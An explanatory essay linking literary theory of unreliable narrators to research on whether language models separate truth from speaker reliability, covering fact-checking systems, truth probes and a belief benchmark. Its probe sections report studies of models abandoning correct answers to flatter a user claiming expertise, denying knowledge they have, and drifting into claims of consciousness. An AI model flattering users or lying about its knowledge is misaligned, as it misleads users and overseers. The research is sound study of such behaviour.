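# Can language models tell when a narrator is unreliable or lying?

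## What makes a narrator unreliable, and why that differs from saying something false

An unreliable narrator is a storyteller whose account or judgement the reader has reason to doubt. The American critic Wayne C. Booth named the device in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), though novelists had long used it. Some unreliable narrators lie, but many more are honest and mistaken. Huckleberry Finn, who narrates Mark Twain's novel, faithfully describes what he sees but often doesn't understand what it means. Readers use the text itself to judge how far to trust a narrator, and people make similar judgements about witnesses, online reviews and a friend's version of an argument.

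Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text of all these kinds, and people now ask them to summarise, check and weigh accounts whose tellers may be mistaken or dishonest. Whether a model can tell depends a good deal on what "tell" means, because spotting a false statement, spotting a liar and recognising that an honest person was in no position to know are different skills. Researchers test these skills with different materials, and a good score on one is weak evidence of ability in the others.

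### One sentence, four cases

Suppose the narrator of a crime story says, "I locked the door at nine." The claim is true if it matches the facts of the story's world. The narrator is sincere if he believes what he says. He is competent if he was in a position to know and judge what he reports, for example because he was sober and the clock was right. His reliability is how far one can trust what he says across many claims, and it depends on both his sincerity and his competence.

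Truth and sincerity can vary independently, which gives four cases.

| The claim is | What happened | What the narrator believes | Result of a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and sincere | He locked the door at nine | He locked it | Passes |
| False and sincere | He locked it the night before and has mixed up the two evenings | He locked it | Fails |
| False and insincere | He left it open for an accomplice | He left it open | Fails |
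| True and insincere | He turned the key out of habit and forgot | He left it open for an accomplice | Passes |

Suppose three men each tell a detective that they locked a door. The first has mixed up his evenings, the second left the door open on purpose, and the third thinks he left it unlocked but turned the key out of habit. The lock's electronic log would show her that the first two statements are false, but not which of those two men was lying. It would also show that the third man's statement is true, even though he meant to deceive her. He still counts as a deceiver under a definition from deception research quoted in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025), in which a deceiver tries to produce beliefs contrary to what he thinks is true.

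A perfect test of sincerity would sort the four men differently, flagging both would-be accomplices and clearing the muddled one. The two tests agree about the honest man with a good memory and the successful liar, but disagree about the other two. So if researchers test a model only on honest truths and outright lies, they cannot find out whether it is detecting falsehood or insincerity.

A narrator's competence matters even in the first row. If he was too drunk to remember the evening and assumes he locked up at nine because he always does, he may be both sincere and correct, but his word is still weak evidence.

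Köppe and Kindt (2011), in *Unreliable Narration With a Narrator and Without*, point out that in everyday life people do not call someone unreliable over one mistake. The person has to err repeatedly, or badly, or in combination with other suspicious behaviour. People can also disbelieve a generally reliable friend on one point, or accept one story from someone with a poor record. For fiction, Köppe and Kindt defend a stricter definition, on which a single inaccuracy can be enough to make a narrator unreliable, because readers attach importance to small details in artistic texts. If the narrator of a crime story is wrong about a door even once, the reader will wonder why the author included the mistake.

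A narrator can also mislead without saying anything false. If he did lock the door at nine but unlocked it at ten, and mentions only the locking, his statement is true. Köppe and Kindt still count this as unreliability, because the reader ends up with a false belief, just as if the narrator had lied. They mention Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, whose readers realise only towards the end that they should not have trusted the narrator's report. Withholding information doesn't always make a narrator unreliable. A suspense plot does it too, but its readers know that the outcome is still open, so they form no false belief about it.

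### Booth's definition, and whether it leaves out liars

Booth called a narrator reliable when he "speaks for or acts in accordance with the ...", and unreliable when he does not. This definition mentions neither truth nor lying. By the norms of the work, Booth meant those of the implied author, the picture of events and values that the text as a whole conveys. The implied author is distinct from both the narrator and the historical person who wrote the book. A narrator can differ from the implied author in morals, like the vicious Jason Compson in William Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury*, or in understanding, like Huck Finn.

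A narrator can therefore get every fact right and still be unreliable. Shen's handbook entry *Unreliability* gives an example from Ambrose Bierce's story "Oil of Dog", whose narrator recalls helping his "honest" mother throw babies into a river that he supposes nature had provided for the purpose. The reader believes his account of the events but rejects the word "honest". Köppe and Kindt observe that critics have since come to use a different standard, usually calling a narrator unreliable for distorting the facts of the story. They call this mimetic unreliability and use axiological unreliability for Booth's departure from the norms of the work.

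Brei and colleagues built what they believe is the first labelled collection of texts for identifying unreliable narrators automatically. They left out deliberate deceivers because, as they read Booth, he determined that conscious lying is not a characteristic of unreliable narrators.

In the passage, Booth makes a weaker claim, about how often unreliability involves lying. He wrote that unreliability is not "ordinarily a matter of lying", and in the same sentence called deliberately deceptive narrators "a major resource of some modern novelists", with Albert Camus's *The Fall* as an example. The words that Brei and colleagues quote come from the next sentence and describe a narrator who is simply mistaken, which Booth says is what happens "most often". He is blunter in a footnote, where he responds to another critic's argument that the governess who narrates Henry James's *The Turn of the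 Screw* cannot be a pathological liar because first-person fiction requires confidence in the narrator. Booth replied that, whatever was true in James's time, modern fiction has no such convention, and a narrator's tale may turn out to be a dream or a falsehood.

Brei and colleagues chose to study only honest error, which is a sensible way to narrow a hard task. But a model that does well on their texts may still fail to recognise a narrator who lies.

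### Unreliability as something readers supply

In *Reconceptualizing the Theory and Generic Scope of Unreliable Narration*, Ansgar Nünning thinks that the implied author is too elusive a notion for Booth to define unreliability by. Readers have to construct the implied author's norms for themselves, but speaking of *the* implied author suggests that there is only one correct way to do it. Nünning found that critics appeal to "normal moral standards" and "basic common sense", and concluded that in practice they compare the narrator with their own idea of what is normal.

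Nünning proposes instead that a narrator becomes unreliable only when a reader uses unreliability to explain inconsistencies in the text. Suppose the narrator locks the door at nine, nobody touches it, and on the next page it stands open. One reader might decide that the author made a mistake, another that this is a ghost story, and a third that the narrator is confused or lying. Tamar Yacobi, whose work Shen summarises, treats such explanations as rival ways of resolving the same incongruity.

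He thinks readers need evidence from the text to judge a narrator unreliable. This evidence includes contradictions, mismatches between what narrators say and do, and conflicting accounts of the same event. But readers also need their own standards to interpret it, including their knowledge of the world, their ideas about normal psychology and their sense of genre. For example, a narrator who would seem deranged in a realist novel may be quite reliable in science fiction.

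If Nünning is right, the answer key of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions for comparing models) records an interpretation rather than a fact about the text. Brei and colleagues, for example, had ten annotators with training in English literature label 817 short texts, with at least two annotators for each text. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.71 to 0.75 across the three forms of unreliability they asked about. When annotators disagreed, they discussed the text and settled on one label.

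On Booth's view, agreement at that level suggests that the annotators were detecting something in the texts, and the discussions corrected their errors. Nünning's view implies that the agreement arises partly because people with similar educations bring similar standards, and that the discussions removed defensible readings. A model that disagrees with the final label may be wrong, or it may have reached a reading that one of the annotators gave up.

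Shen objects that under a theory like Nünning's, no reading can count as a misreading. Nünning had remarked that a pederast would find nothing wrong with *Lolita*, the Vladimir Nabokov novel whose narrator sexually abuses a child. Shen argues that the author builds the gap between himself and his narrator into the text before anyone interprets it, so a reader who misses it because he shares the narrator's values has misread the text. Shen adds that Nünning slips back towards Booth's approach when he discusses textual signals, and that in 2005 Nünning proposed combining the two approaches.

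Nünning's most persuasive examples concern moral judgement, where readers differ. His argument is weaker when the story establishes that the narrator was wrong, for instance by having him later admit that he never went near the door. A benchmark label for such an error is better supported than one for the narrator's character or values.

### What has gone wrong, and why

In a 2003 article that Shen discusses, Greta Olson divides unreliable narrators by the cause of their unreliability. Fallible narrators get things wrong because of external circumstances, such as arriving late or being in a dark room, while untrustworthy narrators do so because of their own disposition. Readers tend to excuse fallible narrators and become sceptical of untrustworthy ones.

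A narrator can be untrustworthy in Olson's sense without lying, as when a vain man sincerely remembers himself as the careful one who always locks up. Olson's distinction between fallible and untrustworthy narrators therefore differs from the one between mistaken and lying narrators. Shen finds Olson's distinction valuable but the labels poor, partly because Booth had used "fallible", "untrustworthy" and "unreliable" interchangeably. Shen also insists that even honest narrators are unreliable if they fail to report, interpret or evaluate events correctly or sufficiently.

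Those three tasks come from James Phelan, who classifies unreliability by what the narrator is doing when it occurs. Phelan's *Narration as Characterization in First-Person Realist Fiction* (2025) defines reliability as the extent to which the author endorses the narrator's reporting, interpreting and evaluating. Huck Finn, for example, complains that before supper he had to wait for the widow to lower her head and "grumble a little over the victuals", though there was nothing much wrong with the food. She is saying grace, so Huck reports the sound accurately but misinterprets it. In earlier work, which Shen describes, Phelan identified six types of unreliability, because a narrator can fail at each task either by being wrong or by falling short. The man who mentions locking the door but not unlocking it is under-reporting.

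The locked-door example can be extended to include interpretation and evaluation: "I locked the door at nine. She had obviously gone home. It was the considerate thing to do." If she was outside in the snow, hammering to get in, the report is true, the interpretation is false and the evaluation is badly wrong. We can check only the report against the detective's log. If annotators label the whole passage "unreliable", a model can get credit for matching that label without identifying which part failed.

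### Who can deceive whom

Deception in a novel can involve more parties than the speaker and listener of a conversation. One character can lie to another, or to the narrator, who then repeats the lie in good faith. The narrator can deceive himself or the person he is addressing inside the story, whom critics call the narratee. The author can also mislead the reader, through either a lying narrator or an honest one who is mistaken.

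Phelan describes the arrangement as one text with two tellers, two audiences and two sets of purposes. The narrator speaks to the narratee, and the author uses the same words to communicate with the reader. The two tellers may want opposite things. The man with the door wants the police to believe him, while the author may want the reader to notice that he cannot be telling the truth. Booth called this a "secret communion" between author and reader. In *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, by contrast, Christie and her narrator both hide the truth from the reader for most of the book.

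Readers trust an author's own word in a way they wouldn't trust a real person's. Booth opens his book with the line that introduces Job as "perfect and upright". If a friend said this about someone, we would allow for the friend's partiality and for human error. Readers of Job have to accept it without question to follow the story, and Booth notes that no real witness ever gets that degree of trust. Authors have this authority because, with some complications, the text itself determines what is true in the story. When they mislead readers, they usually do it through their choice of who speaks, what that person leaves out and when the reader learns of the omission.

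In news and conversation, the author and the speaker are normally the same person, making claims about a world that exists regardless of what anyone writes. A journalist who quotes a lying source in good faith is a partial exception, in much the same position as a narrator fooled by a character. People also leave things out for decent reasons. In the newsletter essay *unreliable narrator*, Alison Booth mentions a neighbour's criminal conviction, declines to go into a story she knows only from hearsay, and tells her readers that she is "underreporting, but not to be deceptive".

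Still, Shen observes that unreliability in literature is usually a device the author uses deliberately, whereas in other narratives it more often comes from the author's own limitations. A novelist who wants readers to notice that a narrator is unreliable will leave evidence in the text. The writer of a mistaken hotel review isn't trying to reveal the mistake, and the text may contain no trace of it, so a reader could find it only by checking the hotel itself. Brei and colleagues propose to train models on fiction and then apply them to blog posts, forum posts and hotel reviews. This will work only if the signs novelists include on purpose resemble the ones ordinary people leave unintentionally.

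## How models separate true statements from false ones, and whether they also register who is speaking

The detective in the earlier example could check the men's statements against the lock's electronic log without deciding whether to trust any of them. Automated fact-checking similarly compares a claim with evidence from a source other than the speaker. Language models can also separate many true statements from false ones without being given evidence, and researchers can detect this distinction in the models' internal activity. It is harder to establish whether a model separately registers how trustworthy the speaker is, because in most text the reliable speakers are also the ones making true statements.

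### Checking a claim against evidence

A fact-checking system first picks out the sentences in an article that make claims worth checking, and it may look up whether someone has already checked them. It then searches for evidence, compares it with each claim and gives a verdict, sometimes with a short explanation. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes an entry in a fact-checking competition, sets out this sequence, and *OpenFC* (2026) gives similar stages for the field as a whole.

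Suppose an article reports that the minister closed the harbour in May after two ships collided there. The system splits this into smaller claims: two ships collided in the harbour, the minister closed it, the closure began in May, and it followed the collision. It searches for evidence on each and finds an official notice that dates the closure to June. It labels the claim about the date "refuted", and may label the others "supported" or "not enough information". *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that splitting helps because strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh the evidence against a third, so a system that judges the whole sentence at once may accept it.

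A fact-checking system can give a wrong verdict because it never found the evidence or because it misused evidence it had. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by tracing the known evidence for 293 claims through a system built on one open-weights model with 9 billion parameters. The system first searched small collections containing only passages that annotators had marked as relevant. A single search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases, and automatic rules for validating verdicts overrode its decision in the other 18.

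One of the test claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The system retrieved the sentence that contradicts this, and the model's written reasoning was that the claim was refuted, but the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no supporting passage backed it. When Pavlíček and colleagues made the system search about twenty million Wikipedia passages or, for real-world claims, the full archived web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search strategies did not recover the loss.

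A companion study by the same group, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), removed the need to search. It gave several open-weights models the right evidence for 300 real-world claims, mixed with passages about other claims. The 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly. The larger models gave no verdict far more often, and were no more accurate when they did give one. All of these models are small by current standards, so their scores don't show what the best systems can do.

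This procedure doesn't require a model to judge the person who made the claim. The models in the fixed-evidence study did receive the speaker's name and the date, which a checker sometimes needs. The name is there to settle what the claim means, since nobody can check "we halved unemployment" without knowing who "we" are. A model might also treat a notorious name as a reason for doubt, but the task doesn't require that, and the evidence should decide the verdict.

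Some systems have used information about the speaker more directly. LIAR, a 2017 collection of political statements, includes each speaker's party and record of past accuracy, which *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes as strongly predictive of whether a statement was true. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that automated fact-checking has not traditionally included judging sources, though some researchers now propose it as an extra step. To judge the sources that supply evidence, *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) relies on Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings of news outlets, but notes that an outlet's reliability may vary by topic and over time, which a fixed rating misses.

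In all these cases, reliability is a proxy for whether a claim is true. A politician who is often wrong gets a low score whether he lies or is misinformed. That is enough for checking news, but a reader of fiction usually wants to know whether the narrator is lying or mistaken.

### Truth probes

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers transforms. A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers feed the model statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France", record the activations from one layer, and fit the classifier using labels that mark each statement as true or false. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total passes a threshold. The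 weights define a direction in the space of activations, and true statements lie further along it than false ones. Researchers then test the probe on statements that were not used to fit it.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, fitted such a probe to Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta. In the middle and late layers, the probe was over 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about which languages people speak.

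*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same direction marks every kind of truth, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Its statements were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. It scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and also did well on the other four. A probe trained only on facts such as the boiling point of water can therefore separate true statements about Middle-earth from false ones. The fictional statements were of the type "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which a model can memorise from its training text as it does capital cities. They did not require it to work out whether a narrator had got something wrong.

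The same probes were close to useless on two other sets, scoring about 0.55. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They kept the cases where the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as dishonest responses because they broke that instruction. A probe trained on this second set ranked ordinary true statements below false ones more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.28. When truth and honesty diverge, a probe for one may fail to detect the other or may rank statements in reverse.

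A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both broad and narrow truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of the two. Training a model to be a chat assistant also seems to rearrange these directions. Probes fitted to other kinds of truth detected the flattering lies somewhat better in the version of Llama 70B without chat training, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

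### What else a probe might be measuring

True and false statements differ in more than their truth. "Paris is the capital of France" appears far more often in ordinary text than "Rome is the capital of France", so a language model assigns it a higher probability. A probe might therefore separate true statements from false ones by how probable they are, or by how well they fit the surrounding text. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, acknowledge both possibilities for their own probes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists features that earlier probes turned out to have relied on, including negation, writing style and the probability of the text. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that a probe can learn the task from its training examples without revealing what the model itself encodes.

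Context makes the problem worse. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that preceding sentences often changed the probes' outputs even when they had no bearing on whether the statement was true. Some sensitivity to context is desirable, because a probe should rate "the door was shut" as less true after a sentence saying that the door was open.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, saw larger effects in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a factuality direction to yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. To keep it from just tracking the answer the model was about to give, they included versions of the questions that followed an instruction to answer everything with its opposite. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot came to insist that it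 was conscious, or to describe itself as a god. Basic science facts mostly kept their positions along the direction, but for questions on the conversation's topic the order reversed, so that false answers now scored as factual and true ones did not. When the script was an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the model took each side.

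A story had much less effect. The model's factuality readings hardly changed after it had apparently written a science-fiction tale about a civilisation inside the sun, and they changed only somewhat more after a tale about a conscious language model with its own name. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the readings follow the role the model is playing, and that openly labelled fiction does not put it in a role to the same degree. They tested only a handful of conversations and stories, but their results make it hard to treat a truth probe as a measure of a fixed store of facts. The probe may instead measure something closer to what counts as true at that point in the text.

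### Why predicting text would produce a truth signal

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and nobody tells them which sentences are true. Ravfogel and colleagues propose the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" to explain why models develop a truth signal anyway. In natural text, they suggest, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can therefore better predict the next one.

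They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled how certain each mentioned event was. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false in about 0.044% of pairs. The actual figure was 0.090%, so if one mention in an article is certainly false, the chance that another one is rises from about 2% to about 4%.

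This evidence may be weaker than it looks. Such labels usually record how an article presents an event. If an accurate report states that the minister did not resign, annotators could mark the resignation as certainly false, even though nobody said anything untrue. The figures would then show that denials cluster, not that false statements do.

Ravfogel and colleagues also built an artificial world where the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ (rho), both attributes are correct. Otherwise, each attribute is a separate random choice from the list of possible attributes.

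Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and must predict the last one, out of N possible attributes, where N is large. Its loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually comes next.

- If the model can tell whether the example is truthful, it predicts the correct attribute with certainty in truthful examples and loses nothing. In the others it can only spread its bets evenly, and loses log₂ N bits. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ N.
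- If it can't tell, it has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over the whole list. It loses −log₂ ρ bits in truthful examples and log₂ N − log₂(1 − ρ) bits in the others.

Averaging the hedging model's losses and subtracting those of the informed model makes the log₂ N terms cancel. What remains is the benefit of knowing whether the text is truthful:

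H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the entropy of a coin that lands on "truthful" with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.8, it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits per prediction. For ρ = 0.99, it is about 0.08 bits, because a model that always assumes the text is truthful will rarely be wrong. The benefit peaks at one bit when half the texts are truthful.

The model can get nearly all of this benefit because the first half of an example reveals the answer. With 512 possible attributes, a random one is correct only one time in 512.

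### How the signal becomes readable

The hypothesis explains why registering truthfulness would help a model, but a probe can find the signal only if a straight boundary separates true examples from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues traced how this separation arises in the smallest version of their model, a one-layer transformer.

By the time the model reaches the second subject, it has combined information from the first subject and the first attribute. When it processes "capital of France", it adds a component for the attribute it has memorised, Paris, and subtracts one for France. When it processes the attribute given in the text, it subtracts a component for that attribute and adds one for the country it belongs to. If the text has "Paris", the two Paris components cancel, as do the two France components. If the text has "Rome", the model is left with plus Paris, minus France, minus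 Rome and plus Italy.

A linear probe cannot yet use these leftovers, because they point in a different direction for each false pairing. The false examples therefore surround the true ones, and no straight cut can separate the two groups. The layer norm, a standard step in language models that rescales each list of activations to a fixed length, makes them separable.

Suppose that every leftover component has size 1, and that all examples also share one constant component of size 1. After the cancellation, a true example has length 1, so rescaling leaves its constant component at 1. A false example has four extra components and a length of √5, so rescaling shrinks its constant component to about 0.45. A probe can tell the two apart from that one number. The same rescaling makes the model more confident in its memorised answer for the second subject when the first statement was true. Ravfogel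 and colleagues prove that, at the first attribute, a linear boundary separates true from false in this toy model only when the layer norm is present.

A less restricted version, trained on examples that were 99% truthful, memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data but developed the truth signal only after about 7,500. The delay was longer when truthful examples were more common, as one would expect if the signal develops because it is useful. Small transformers with several layers also memorised facts first and developed the signal later when they were trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false.

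Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false sentences make a full-sized model, Llama 3 8B, less likely to complete the next sentence correctly. They gave it a sentence to complete about the language someone speaks, after other sentences of the same kind. The probability of the correct answer was about four and a half times lower when the preceding sentences were false than when they were true. Pushing the model's activations along its truth direction tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

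Both results fit the hypothesis, but a model that just copies the pattern of earlier sentences might also follow wrong answers with another. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth signal could arise and doubt it is the only one.

If this account is right, the signal has a limitation that matters for judging narrators. In the artificial world, a single variable determines whether a whole example is truthful. When a probe reads the model at the second subject, the second attribute has not appeared yet, so there is no second claim to evaluate. The probe is picking up a prediction of whether the text will be truthful, based on the one claim already made. The truth of that claim and the reliability of the text are the same thing in this world and closely related in real text, so blending them helps a model predict the next word.

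The blended signal would mislead a model about the man who turned the key out of habit while believing he had left the door open. His statement is true, but if the rest of his account is full of lies, the signal would rate it as less likely to be true. It would do the same to an honest but muddled narrator's true statements. It also couldn't distinguish the two narrators, because the false attributes in the artificial world are random and nobody there lies or makes an honest mistake.

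### Whether models ever keep the two apart

An older idea, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that language models learn to imitate different kinds of writer, or personas, some truthful and some not. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this persona hypothesis as tying truthfulness to wording, such as the formal style of Wikipedia or the casual style of social media. Ravfogel and colleagues' own artificial examples contain no such clues, which shows that a truth signal can arise without stylistic clues, but not that large models ignore style when it is available.

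Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a marker of reliability can affect what a model learns. They trained models on invented definitions that carried meaningless tags. One tag marked definitions that were consistent with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and another marked definitions that were not. When the models then trained on new definitions, they made more use of those with the tag that had marked consistent definitions. The tag must have made the difference, because the content of a new definition could not reveal whether it was correct. But a tag is a much simpler clue than a narrator's character, and the experiment measured the models' answers, not how they represented reliability internally.

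Sturgeon and colleagues come closer to that question. They had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play historical characters, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, and collected statements that are false today. People of the time believed some of these, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and would have recognised the others as false. A probe told the two groups apart with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). The truth probe gave both groups similar low scores (−1.10 for the old beliefs and −0.97 for the other falsehoods). It gave a much higher score (+0.41) to statements that are true today and that people of the time accepted.

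This is good evidence that a model can represent that people once believed something without treating the belief as true. It is also weak evidence against the idea that truth probes simply measure how familiar a statement is, since old books assert many of these beliefs. It is not decisive, because modern texts mention the aether mostly to reject it.

The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. Two directions chosen at random in such a large space are also nearly at right angles, as Sturgeon and colleagues note. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine only moderately predicted whether a probe would work on another kind of statement (R² = 0.56), while a version that accounts for how the activations vary predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The probe might also have learned a difference in content between superseded theories and claims that were already known to be wrong.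 Since no statement appeared in both groups, the result can't show how the model would treat the same claim from two different speakers.

When given a prompt describing the character, Llama stayed in character on every question about its identity. The truth probe's scores fell for every category of statement, but by only 0.91 for the beliefs of the period, compared with 1.88 for the other period falsehoods. The truth signal therefore shifted slightly in the character's favour, but not nearly enough for the old beliefs to score as true. Models that Sturgeon and colleagues had trained further on a character's answers also readily dropped the character's false beliefs when challenged. Llama stood by those beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the period.

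The researchers also tested models that had become much more broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, that training raised Llama's scores by 0.28 for falsehoods such as the denial of historical atrocities. Ordinary character training raised the scores for old beliefs by only 0.05.

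These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who found that factuality readings reversed when Gemma took on a role. The difference may come from the models or from the questions, since the reversals occurred on questions about the subject the conversation had just covered. *Not One Belief* cites other evidence that a speaker's assertions can affect the truth signal. In an experiment with two models in dialogue, one model's assertion shifted the other's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

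Al Zami and colleagues looked for a knowledge direction and a persona direction in the same models. They studied lies told by the models themselves, in which a model denies knowing an answer it has been able to give elsewhere. For the persona direction, they had each model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations for the two. For the knowledge direction, they used 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and scripted the same denial after each one.

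They then compared lies with honest denials that used the same words. For Llama, those words were "I do not know the answer." The table's last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Knowledge direction (AUROC) | Best persona direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
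| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat chance on Llama and Mistral, barely beat it on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Persona directions mostly tracked the wording of the answers. One built from characters who deny or admit what they know flagged 88% of Llama's lies, but also 95% of its honest denials of knowledge. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so in effect it was detecting the words "I don't know".

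Al Zami and colleagues point out that the lies and the honest denials in this comparison answered different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly reflect what the questions were about. Even so, the results on Llama and Mistral suggest that what a model knows can be separated from how it speaks. How a speaker sounds is a poor guide to reliability, however, because a liar can sound just like an honest witness.

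*Do You Trust Me?* (2026) reports that probes can partly recover trustworthiness from the activations of Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral models. This result alone doesn't show that the models represent trustworthiness itself, because trustworthy texts also tend to be accurate and well written, and a probe could be detecting those qualities instead.

### An experiment that could show separation

Research lacks a test that varies the speaker's reliability and the truth of the claim independently. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews behavioural studies of how models weigh sources. These studies look at a model's answers, which can't show whether the model combined two signals or had only one.

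*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a source whose past reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time, and pairs each record with different reports about what will happen next. To test whether models register who is speaking as well as whether a statement is true, one could replace these forecasts with claims known to be true or false. A witness with a good record and a witness with a bad one would each state that Paris is the capital of France, and each would also state that Rome is. Both witnesses would use the same wording, so only the earlier description of the witness would differ.

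Researchers would then train a truth probe on only the reliable witness's claims and test it on the unreliable witness's, and train a reliability probe on only true claims and test it on false ones. If the model represents truth and reliability separately, both probes should still work on the claims they weren't trained on. If it combines them into a single signal, the truth probe should score the unreliable witness's true claims too low, and the reliability probe should classify the reliable witness as unreliable when that witness makes a rare error. It would also help to read the activations just before each claim begins, when the model can have registered the witness's record but not whether the claim is true.

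The model would already have to be able to judge the claims for itself. If a witness reports what happened behind a closed door, a reader should believe a reliable witness more than an unreliable one, so a shift in the truth probe with the speaker's reliability would reflect good reasoning rather than confusion. Researchers could still use such claims in a second step, pushing the activations along the reliability direction to see whether the model becomes more willing to accept an unverifiable report while its answers about Paris stay the same.

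A reliability probe could pass these tests without detecting why a witness is unreliable. Testing this would require two witnesses with equally bad records, one who lies and one who is honest but has poor eyesight. If the probe gave them the same score, researchers would have to look elsewhere in the model for evidence that it distinguishes a lying narrator from a mistaken one.

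## Whether models keep what a speaker believes apart from what is true

To tell a lying narrator from a mistaken one, a reader has to keep track of what happened and, separately, what the narrator thinks happened. For example, a narrator might say "She had obviously gone home" while the woman is hammering on his door in the snow. If he is sincere, the reader needs to remember both that she is outside and that he believes she has left. The reader needs the first fact to avoid believing him and the second to explain why he leaves her there.

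English verbs help to mark the difference between what someone believes and what is true. "He knows that she has gone" implies that she has gone, whereas "he believes that she has gone" leaves open whether she has. "Someone said that she had gone" also leaves open whether the speaker believes it. Narrators often assert things without any such marker, and readers assume that they believe what they assert unless something suggests otherwise. Researchers have tested language models on belief verbs, on reported speech and on the link between asserting something and believing it.

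### The KaBLE benchmark

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions made by putting 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, into 13 templates. One question begins "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asks whether the speaker believes this. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer is yes because the speaker has just stated the belief, even though the claim is false.

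These are some of the templates, with p standing for the statement:

| Opening | Question | Accepted if p is true | Accepted if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know that p | Is it true that p? | Yes | No fixed answer |
| I believe that p | Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| I believe that p | Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that p | Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
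| James believes that p, Mary does not | Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |

The best-known results come from a later version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, which covers 24 models. When asked to confirm a first-person belief, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time if the belief was true and 64.4% if it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones.

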